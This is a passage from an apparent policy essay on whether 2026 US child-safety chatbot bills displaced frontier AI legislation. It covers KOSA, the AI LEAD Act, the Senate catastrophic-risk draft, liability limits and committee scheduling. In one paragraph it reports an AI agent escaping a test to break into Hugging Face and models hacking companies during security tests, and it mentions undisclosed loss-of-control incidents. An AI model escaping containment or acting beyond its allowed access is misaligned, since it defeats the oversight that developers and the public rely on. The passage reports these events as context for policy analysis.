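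Montoya still opposed the amended Colorado bill because it kept the phrase "technically feasible", according to the Miami Herald. The legislature passed it anyway, and parents urged the governor to veto it, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the state's Department of Law was inviting comments on possible rules under the new act. So officials may be able to make a vague law more demanding even if legislators refuse to reopen it, but they could hardly use a chatbot law to regulate frontier models.

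### Why legislatures run out of attention

Political scientists have a general explanation for why passing one bill can delay another. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments usually have enough information about problems but can't attend to them all. Congress partly gets around this limit by dividing work among committees, which can study many subjects at the same time. But a major policy change needs the attention of the whole institution, which has to take up subjects in turn.

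In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) describes the same bottleneck as a "serial shift" from handling many issues at once to deciding one at a time. He adds that choosing an issue also means choosing the advocates and disputes that come with it. If a chamber takes up a bill on companion chatbots for minors, it will probably hear much more from parents and privacy groups than from people who study biological weapons.

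Jones and Baumgartner call the result a "crowding effect". A warning that would lead to action in a quiet period may not do so when the agenda is full, even though the danger is the same.

The capacity is limited but not fixed. Congress held around 1,700 hearings a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, and the number dropped sharply after Republicans took control of both chambers. Congress also shifts its attention within a subject. In the decade after the Second World War, about 60% of its hearing time on business went to promoting it, for example by helping small firms. By 1969 the share was under 20%, and most of the rest went to regulation.

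A corporate scandal often led to demands for regulation, while someone else asked Congress for subsidies without much thought for how the two fitted together. Congress seldom decided first how much attention business deserved and then how to divide it. Jones and Baumgartner think Congress treats every subject this way. Brundage's patchwork is therefore roughly what we should expect from Congress by default.

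Their evidence does not show which issue loses attention when another gains it. Their comparison of Gallup polls with congressional hearings resembles the one DeGolia discusses. When more people named health care as the most important problem, Congress held more hearings on health, but also on the environment, crime, science and foreign trade. It held fewer on agriculture, transportation and defense. By analogy, a surge of interest in children's chatbots might lead Congress to spend less time on frontier models, less on something unrelated to AI, or more on frontier models.

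A limit on legislative attention is different from a limit on how much people can worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared people's attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China as COVID-19 arrived. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less.

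Similar evidence exists for AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to participants in three experiments, with 10,800 people in all. Headlines about AI threatening human survival raised people's ratings of that danger by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. (In one experiment people rated the impact of the immediate harms somewhat lower, but this did not happen again in the next.)

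The study tested whether catastrophic risk distracts people from present harms. Leicht worries about the reverse, and the paper does not report whether stories about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the finding also leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Voters can worry about both lonely teenagers and engineered pandemics, but Senate leaders have limited floor time and must choose which bills to take up.

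### Three versions of the claim

People who say that child-protection bills crowd out frontier bills may mean that any child-protection bill does, that only narrow ones do, or that this happens only when safety advocates devote their own staff and money to child-protection bills. Each claim requires different evidence and leads to different advice.

If every child-protection bill displaces frontier bills, safety advocates should be sorry to see even a well-drafted one advance. The bottleneck in Congress makes such displacement possible, but it does not happen everywhere. California's legislature passed both a frontier bill (SB 53) and a child-protection bill (AB 1064) in 2025. Safety advocates could also do little to prevent displacement, because the agenda would be nearly as crowded without their help. Parents, child-safety groups and many legislators already want these bills. Mitchell's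 *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids from AI Threats* describes one new coalition that planned to spend at least eight figures in a single year. Even OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Semafor that "Kids’ safety is the issue the public most cares about".

Leicht and the Colorado campaigner make the more limited claim that weak or narrow bills use up the opportunity. They would disagree about which bills those are. The campaigner cites the GUARD Act as strong protection, but its central provision is an age gate, which is Leicht's standard example of a narrow fix. A bill can be strict with companies and still cover only a small part of what AI systems do. The breadth of a bill matters more than its strictness to someone concerned with catastrophic risk.

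One reply is that narrow fixes have not ended the pressure so far. Character.AI said in 2025 that it would bar users under 18, around the time OpenAI was introducing parental controls. Lawmakers then wrote dozens of state bills, and the GUARD Act won its unanimous committee vote in 2026. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies could quickly end the pressure with such fixes. The reply is only partial, because the continued pressure has mostly produced more bills about children. The spillover that Kingdon described could still extend some of that pressure to frontier models.

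Another reply, in the spirit of Salib's defense of imperfect bills, is that Leicht's essay gives goals and a preferred method but no alternative bill. Safety advocates could answer this objection by trying to amend the children's bills, for example by adding audits that cover more than risks to children.

The claim about staff and money is the hardest to dismiss. If child-protection bills already have rich and popular backers, an extra lobbyist from a small AI safety group will rarely change the outcome, while the same person might be one of only a few working on a frontier bill. AI safety advocates who support child-protection bills may also lose some credibility. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines that people would wonder how seriously an astronomer took her own warning that an asteroid may hit the Earth if she spent her spare time campaigning for zoning reform.

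Chatbots that harm children are related to AI safety, and a safety advocate who had nothing to say about them might look odd. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the movement raised the alarm too early, before it had a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. On that view, staff time spent on chatbot bills wins the movement allies, which makes it worthwhile even if the advocates don't change the outcome of a bill.

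Allies also limit what a group can agree to. In another essay, *the flood*, Leicht argues that child-safety groups, labor unions and populists would never accept a deal that gave up state AI laws in return for narrow AI safety rules. He thinks safety advocates hurt the federal Trahan-Obernolte bill by relying on such a coalition, though he concedes that nobody knows how many co-sponsors this deterred. Signing a joint letter about chatbots takes a safety group little staff time, but may make it harder for the group to accept such a deal later.

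## Whether liability and duty-of-care rules carry over to catastrophic risk

If the precedent argument is right, duties first written to protect children will reappear in bills about catastrophic risk, in similar words or from the same drafters. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" for the developers of the most advanced models, a month after a Senate committee had approved a duty of the same name for online platforms that children use. This seemed to fit the argument, but the two duties would work very differently.

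The term "duty of care" comes from negligence law. A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and so caused their injury. Product liability mostly depends on whether the product was defective, and under strict liability a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful. A legislature can also write a "duty of care" into a statute and let a government agency enforce it, in which case the agency can act before anyone is injured.

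### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, is mainly a social media bill. The Senate passed an earlier version 91–3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the current version unanimously on August 5, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Whenever a platform creates or introduces a "design feature", the bill would require it to take reasonable care to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). These harms include suicidal behavior, eating disorders, compulsive use, sexual exploitation and drug sales.

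As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) would limit this duty in several ways. It defines a "design feature" as one that gets minors to use the platform more, such as infinite scrolling or notifications. A harm counts only if a reasonable person would agree that the platform could foresee it and that the feature contributed to it. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty. State attorneys general could sue over several of the bill's other requirements but not this one, and families would get no new right to sue.

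KOSA's duty of care does not clearly apply to chatbots. The bill covers forums for user-generated content, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services, and does not mention chatbots. Character.AI might qualify because its users create and share characters. ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, probably would not, unless a court decided that talking to a machine is messaging.

### The AI LEAD Act

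The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, from Hawley and Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, relies on lawsuits instead. It covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, whatever the age of its users. A developer would be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could all sue in federal court within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights.

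The bill treats deployers, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, more leniently than developers. Deployers take on a developer's liability if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. They can also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's reach, and may then try to recover the money from the developer.

AI LEAD has one special rule for children. Developers normally need not warn of obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not "open and obvious" to a user under 18, according to *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* by Public Knowledge, an internet-policy group that opposes the bill in its current form. The bill otherwise applies equally to adults. This makes it a more useful precedent for frontier oversight than KOSA, because a legislator who wanted to extend it would not have to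 argue that adults deserve the same protection as children.

### The Senate draft on catastrophic risk

The third duty is in a draft by Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The senators had not published any text by September 14 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so outsiders knew about the draft only from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters.

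US Senate negotiators were considering requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). They also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

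Leaving "reasonable" undefined is riskier here than in ordinary negligence law, because judges and juries have long experience deciding what a reasonable driver or doctor does but none deciding how a reasonable developer prevents a pandemic. In practice, the commerce secretary might have to decide, and a new administration could decide differently.

The Reuters reports do not mention compensation for victims or a right for them to sue. They describe something closer to licensing than to negligence, since the government could act on an unconvincing answer before anything went wrong.

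| | KOSA (Senate version) | AI LEAD Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Social media, game, messaging and video services that minors use | Developers of almost any AI system, and some deployers | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Who is protected | Users under 17 | Consumers and businesses | The general public |
| Which harms | A fixed list, including suicidal behavior and compulsive use | Harm from a defective AI system | Catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats |
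| Main remedy | Federal Trade Commission orders and penalties | Damages after the harm | Testing, and blocking a release |
| Who can start a case | Federal Trade Commission | US and state attorneys general, individuals and groups | The federal government |

### Whether the wording or the drafters passed between them

There is no evidence that the Senate draft borrowed KOSA's wording, and nobody can compare the two because the draft's text has not been published. The phrase "duty of care" proves little because it is a standard legal term. Frontier AI bills also used similar language before the chatbot bills did, including the original RAISE Act and California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms.

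The other two bills draw on sources outside AI policy. Cooley's *Comprehensive Online Safety Legislation Comes to the US* (2026) traces KOSA's approach to British, European and Australian online safety laws. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, AI LEAD is partly based on a model product liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators.

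Some of the same people are involved in both debates. Thune was one of KOSA's four original sponsors in 2025, so he had already accepted that a technology company can owe a duty of care. This may have made him more willing to consider one for frontier developers, but his support for both does not show that one led to the other.

Hawley is a better example. He co-wrote both the GUARD Act and AI LEAD, and around the start of October 2026 he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Nextgov's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that liability would give developers more incentive to prevent such attacks. Hawley had already applied this product-liability reasoning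 to chatbots, and here he applied it to a frontier risk. But AI agents had been breaking into computer systems that summer, which would be reason enough to propose such a law even without the chatbot bills.

Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from March 2026, combines KOSA's duty of care, a separate duty for chatbot developers and a product liability scheme much like AI LEAD's, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). For advanced AI, Blackburn proposed mandatory federal evaluations instead of relying on either duty of care, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refuse to take part. ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) objects to putting child protection and frontier oversight in the same bill, and describes some of the children's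 provisions as "only tenuously related to AI".

House members have also kept liability separate from frontier safety rules. The Great American AI Act, the frontier draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, relies on published safety plans, incident reports, third-party audits, civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A separate Trahan draft covers liability for harm by AI agents, as Wu reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). More liability bills are likely, because Democrats included company liability in their AI plans after winning both chambers in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

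Ashkhen Kazaryan, a senior legal fellow at the Future of Free Speech, told the reporter Caitlin Babcock that debates about AI had given "a huge boost" to questions about the duty of care. If she is right, the debate over frontier AI may be helping the child-protection bills at least as much as those bills are helping frontier oversight.

Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a safety group, has written a template state bill that adapts product liability to frontier models. It would classify the models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider its control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols and how the developer tested it before deployment. The institute also offers a stricter bill that would make developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims would not have to prove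 a defect, which the institute calls "a significant hurdle". The institute therefore doubts that ordinary product liability rules are enough for a catastrophe, even though it wants to use them.

### What the courts have decided

Families have already sued under existing law. The Garcia and Raine lawsuits both claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Public Knowledge.

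In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also let claims proceed against Google, which the complaint said had supplied a component.

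Two parts of this ruling could help people harmed by a frontier model. A missing safeguard against weapons requests looks more like a product defect than an idea expressed in its output. If a component supplier can be liable, a frontier developer could also face claims when the user reached its model through another company's app.

The ruling is a weak precedent, though. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume the family's factual claims were true, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others. No jury considered the evidence in *Garcia*, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

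*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in a California state court in August 2025, is more relevant to frontier oversight than *Garcia* because the defendant is a frontier developer and the product is a general assistant. OpenAI's defense is partly that Adam misused ChatGPT in ways its terms forbade. A developer would surely make the same argument if a terrorist misused its model. A ruling on how far users' misuse excuses the developer would therefore be a better guide to catastrophic cases than *Garcia* is. In late 2025, Public Knowledge saw little use in predicting how either case would end.

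Another possible defense is Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In a large group of social media cases in California, a federal court held that Section 230 barred claims about features tied to publishing other people's content. But a chatbot writes its own replies, and Public Knowledge thinks Section 230 does not cover them, although others disagree. Blackburn's draft would repeal the law after two years.

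### First Amendment objections

The free-speech objection to KOSA is that a platform with a duty to prevent depression or eating disorders will remove lawful posts about them to be safe. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). House negotiators shared the worry and dropped the duty of care from their version, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*. Babcock reported that the House passed its package 267–117 in June 2026, with text stating that it does not "impose a duty of care" on platforms.

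KOSA includes an exception meant to meet the objection. As introduced, the bill does not require a platform to stop minors from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content". This makes sense for social media, where the concern is mostly what the platform pushes at a child, but it would work badly for chatbots, which mostly respond to requests. A teenager who asks about suicide methods is specifically requesting content, and so is an attacker who asks how to grow a pathogen. Copying the exception into an AI law could therefore remove much of the duty, but leaving it out would make the law easier to challenge.

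If a court strikes down a child-protection chatbot law, the effect on frontier law will depend on the court's reasons. A ruling that age checks burden adults' access to lawful speech would hardly matter, since frontier bills do not need age checks. A ruling against a duty to protect children from distressing content would matter a little more, but frontier bills are about physical harm to third parties, and an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers is hard to describe as speech.

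If an appeals court held that the First Amendment fully protects chatbot output, any rule about what a frontier model may tell its users would be harder to defend. Some rules might still survive. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, and a frontier developer would not concede that.

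Child-protection cases can also create problems for disclosure rules, which are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept a block on part of a state children's privacy law that required companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought this requirement probably compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A frontier developer could try the same argument against having to publish a safety framework. The state could reply, with what seems the better argument, that a framework describes technical risks and the company's own precautions, whereas the children's privacy law asked companies for opinions about which content harms children.

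Court rulings that uphold child-protection laws may carry over to catastrophic risk less easily than rulings that strike them down. Courts accept that governments have a special interest in protecting minors, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 2025 when it upheld age checks for pornography websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. If a child-protection law survives for this reason, that is little evidence that a law protecting everybody would survive too.

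### The same rules applied to two cases

Suppose Congress passed AI LEAD as Durbin and Hawley summarize it, and two hypothetical cases followed. In the first, a 15-year-old confides in a companion app for four months. The app encourages him to harm himself, and he is badly injured. In the second, a terrorist group uses a frontier model to help produce a pathogen that kills 40,000 people. Both cases lead to a claim that the developer designed the product badly.

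The teenager's lawyers have a good record of what happened because the app stored the conversations. They can point to the messages that came just before the injury and argue that a better design would have ended the role-play or alerted a parent. The company will blame other causes, such as depression or trouble at school. Juries decide similarly difficult disputes in other injury cases.

In the pathogen case, the lawyers may not know which model the group used. If the group ran a model on its own computers, the developer will have no logs. The developer can also say that the group would have succeeded with textbooks or a rival's model, and that the group's members caused the deaths. AI LEAD makes a person who intentionally misuses an AI system liable as if they were a developer, so the group's members would be liable. This would not help the victims if those members are dead or have no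 money.

The victims differ too. The teenager was the company's customer, while nearly all of the 40,000 had no dealings with the frontier developer, and many may never have used AI. Product liability law often lets bystanders sue, but AI LEAD's summary describes liability for harm to a "business or consumer", and it is unclear how far this extends to bystanders. Trahan's separate draft aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

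The biggest difference is timing. Damages come too late to prevent the first teenager's injury, but a lawsuit can lead the company to protect other teenagers. After Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced parental controls and a more restrictive model for minors, and it later stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. Liability works well when harms are frequent, and small enough for a company to survive and learn from them. A developer could not learn this way from a pandemic its model helped cause, but it could learn from smaller failures, such as an agent hacking a company it was not meant to target. That is a good reason to take Hawley and Murphy's proposal seriously, even if nobody expects to collect damages after a catastrophe.

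The duty in the Senate draft avoids most of these difficulties. The commerce secretary would not need to identify a victim or prove what caused a death, because the developer would have to show that its precautions were reasonable before any harm occurred. This supports the Senate draft but not the precedent theory, because the draft drops the need to prove that the developer caused harm, which is what makes AI LEAD a liability law.

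### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Liability has another weakness for catastrophic risk, which stricter rules of proof cannot fix. A company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell. In its simplest form,

expected liability = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* is its size in dollars and *A* is the developer's assets. The term min(*H*, *A*) means whichever of the two is smaller. When the harm is smaller than the assets, the developer faces its full expected cost. When it is larger, the rest falls on the victims or the government. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

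| Illustrative case | *p* | *H* | *A* | Expected harm (*p* × *H*) | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured teenager, large developer | 10% | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| Injured teenager, small companion app | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Catastrophe, large developer | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |

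In the catastrophe case, the developer bears only a fifth of the expected harm. Suppose a $400 million safeguard would remove the risk completely. Society would benefit from buying it, because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $200 million, so a developer that cared only about its liability would refuse. If the harm were $10 trillion, the safeguard would be worth ten times as much to society but no more to the developer.

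The incentive could be even weaker in practice. The formula is based on victims always winning, and a 50% chance of failing to prove causation would cut the expected liability to $100 million. The developer's assets would also probably lose value in the catastrophe, when victims would need them for compensation. But companies care about more than liability. Their staff do not want to cause a pandemic, and their investors could lose all the money they put in, though their losses are also capped at that amount.

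A small companion-app developer, like a developer responsible for a catastrophe, may be unable to pay the damages it owes. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by letting victims sue the deployer when the developer is insolvent, so a large company that used a failed startup's chatbot in its own service might have to pay. This would not solve the problem if a catastrophe caused more damage than both companies together could pay for. Public Knowledge worries that small open-source developers without insurance would face the same legal exposure as OpenAI and stop releasing models.

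### Insurance and prior approval

Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. Suppose the large developer had to buy $300 billion of cover on top of its own $200 billion of assets. If we treat *p* as the chance of a catastrophe in a year, a fair annual premium would be 0.1% of $300 billion, or $300 million. The developer would still bear $200 million of expected liability, so removing the risk would now save it $500 million, and the $400 million safeguard would be worth buying.

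This works only if the insurer can tell how safe the developer is and adjusts the premium to match. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. An insurer that put the chance at 0.01% would charge $30 million, and the developer would again refuse the safeguard. Insurers also probably wouldn't sell the policy, since a single claim could ruin them.

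Nuclear liability law offers a possible compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy the available private insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than it covers. The law limits the total to roughly $16 billion and leaves Congress to deal with anything beyond that. A similar fund for frontier developers would give them a reason to watch each other's safety, but at that size it could cover only a small fraction of the trillion dollars in the example.

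The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, a court could make the developer pay for the risk it took. The developer would then pay before a disaster, while it still has money. The approach works only if a smaller accident happens first and a jury can judge how close it came to being much worse.

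Prior approval does not depend on whether a developer could pay for the damage, because the government can stop a dangerous model before release. The negotiators' proposed power to block releases is a limited form of prior approval. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons, according to Rozen.

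Government approval has its own drawbacks. Officials may block safe models or miss dangerous ones, and a company might argue that an approved model could not have been defective. Controlling releases also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm inside the company before release. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked for mandatory independent audits, examination of models before internal or external deployment, and safety standards set by the government so that companies do not decide for themselves what is reasonable.

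Liability and approval can work together, since approval is better suited to rare disasters and liability to the many smaller harms that officials won't foresee. But a legislator who accepts this division has less reason to think that passing liability rules for children's chatbots will settle the argument about frontier models.

### What the Youth AI Privacy Act lost in committee

The strength of the children's precedents also depends on what survives negotiation. On the day it approved KOSA, the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Youth AI Privacy Act from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would limit manipulative chatbot design, ban chatbot advertising to minors and restrict the use of their data. The committee removed its private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed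 the bill, still welcomed the vote. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) celebrated the bill's unanimous approval without mentioning the removal.

Markey's original bill required the Federal Trade Commission to make rules limiting how long chatbots could use a minor's personal data to shape their replies. The committee also removed that rulemaking power and wrote in a 30-day limit that parents can extend, according to Broadband Breakfast.

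One bill is limited evidence, but KOSA fits the same pattern. Neither bill the committee approved would let a family sue under it. The precedent that senators of both parties will currently support is a federal duty that officials enforce. AI LEAD goes further because it would also let individuals sue.

For someone who mainly wants frontier models to be approved or tested, losing the right to bring private lawsuits is tolerable, but losing rulemaking power is more worrying. Congress can write a 30-day limit on chatbot memory into a statute and leave it unchanged for years, but tests for dangerous capabilities have to change as the models do. Frontier oversight would need an agency with the authority to keep updating those tests, and the committee removed a much smaller version of that authority from a popular children's bill.

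## Whether child-safety bills took the place of frontier bills in Congress

The clearest apparent case of child-safety bills crowding out other AI bills in Congress in 2026 came that summer. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, planned a markup of AI bills before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to Stan. On August 5 the committee approved four children's bills, including KOSA and the Youth AI Privacy Act.

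Child-safety bills crowded out a frontier bill only if the frontier bill was ready for a vote, the child-safety bills took its place, and the committee had no later opening for it. The child-safety bills got the committee's last markup before the recess, but the frontier bill was not ready by then, and the committee met again in September.

### The calendar

| Date in 2026 | Children's bills | Frontier bills |
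|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approves the GUARD Act | |
| May 12 | Cruz promises parents a markup | |
| June 29 | House passes its online safety package, 267–117 | |
| July 21–23 | | Members introduce three bills, including the FRONTIER Act |
| July 29 | | Date Cruz reportedly had in mind for an AI markup |
| August 5 | Senate Commerce Committee approves four bills | Frontier markup now due after the recess |
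| September 16 | | Commerce Committee meets, but on a bill about free speech |
| September 29 | | Cruz and Klobuchar say their talks have stalled |
| November 19 | | House members release an outline of the SAFE AI Act |

The children's bills began several months earlier. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported that Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, were already promoting their CHATBOT Act in late April, two days before the vote on the GUARD Act.

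Most of the frontier bills came after a series of accidents. In July OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the bills that members of Congress introduced that month. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

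The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members, went further. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from their broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its requirements depend on the developer's size. They include model cards (short public descriptions of a model and how the developer tested it), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

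The House passed its children's package more than three weeks before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, so the package did not displace that bill on the House floor, though it may have taken up the time of some of the same staff. Displacement is much harder to rule out in the Senate, where one committee was handling both subjects in the same few weeks.

### The markup that Cruz cancelled

Reports disagree about whether a markup had been scheduled. Stan writes that Cruz cancelled one "scheduled before the August recess". But Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, reported around July 21 that Cruz was considering July 29 for a markup of AI bills and that "nothing is officially scheduled at this point". A lobbying firm's newsletter, Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the final countdown*, described the frontier markup as "delayed until after the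 August recess" and linked the delay to continuing negotiations over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and risk mitigation.

The accounts are compatible if Cruz had a date in mind and dropped it, but they give different reasons. In Stan's version, Cruz chose children over frontier AI, while the newsletter suggests that the frontier bill wasn't finished. Both could be true, since a chairman with an unfinished bill and several finished ones would naturally say he was focusing on the finished ones. Cruz's prepared remarks for August 5, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, do not mention frontier models.

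Even if an AI markup had taken place in July, it might have dealt largely with children rather than frontier models. Cruz was discussing Senator Marsha Blackburn's package with the White House that month, and its best-known part was KOSA. According to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, Cruz said of her bill on July 21 that "it's my intention to mark it up", provided it included narrow language on preemption.

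The children's bills were not a last-minute substitute either, since Cruz had told parents who rallied at the Capitol on May 12 that the committee would advance KOSA and other bills to protect children. "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids," he said, according to The Washington Times (2026). In July, parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to Cruz and to Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asking them to mark up KOSA unchanged.

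This history supports the crowding-out argument in one respect. When time ran short, Cruz kept his promise to the parents and postponed the bill that had no parents backing it, which is consistent with Leicht's view. KOSA also had 75 cosponsors, by Cruz's count, and had passed the Senate once before, which made it an easy choice for a chairman who wanted a success before the recess.

### Whether a frontier bill was ready in August

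The main Senate frontier bill, which Cruz was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar, still had no public text for a committee to amend and vote on. In late July the three were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop doing something.

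On July 30, a week before the children's markup, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). So the lead Democrat in the talks was already planning for September and expected a short delay.

Warner's bill did have a text, but he had introduced it alone, and Cruz had told Politico in June that he would choose bills according to "what bipartisan agreement and consensus can be reached". By that standard, Warner's bill would have had little chance of making the agenda even if the committee had spent August 5 only on AI.

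A single markup can also cover many bills. The August 5 agenda had five, plus Coast Guard promotions, and on November 18 the committee handled twelve bills and four nominations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026). A contested frontier bill would have needed more discussion than, say, the children's bill that mainly orders a study of AI toys, but if the negotiators had finished, Cruz could probably have added their bill to the agenda or held a second meeting.

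The crowding-out argument is stronger when applied to the weeks before the meeting. All five children's bills reached the vote as substitutes, or rewritten versions, and the committee adopted further amendments to the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. Senators and their aides must have spent much of late July on this work. Some of them could have spent that time on the frontier bill, and a fixed date might have forced the negotiators to settle.

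Nobody outside the talks can tell how much an extra week or two in July would have helped, but it probably would not have produced a deal. The senators returned from the recess with their main disagreements unresolved, and they still had no deal by September 29, almost eight weeks after the children's markup.

### The opening in September

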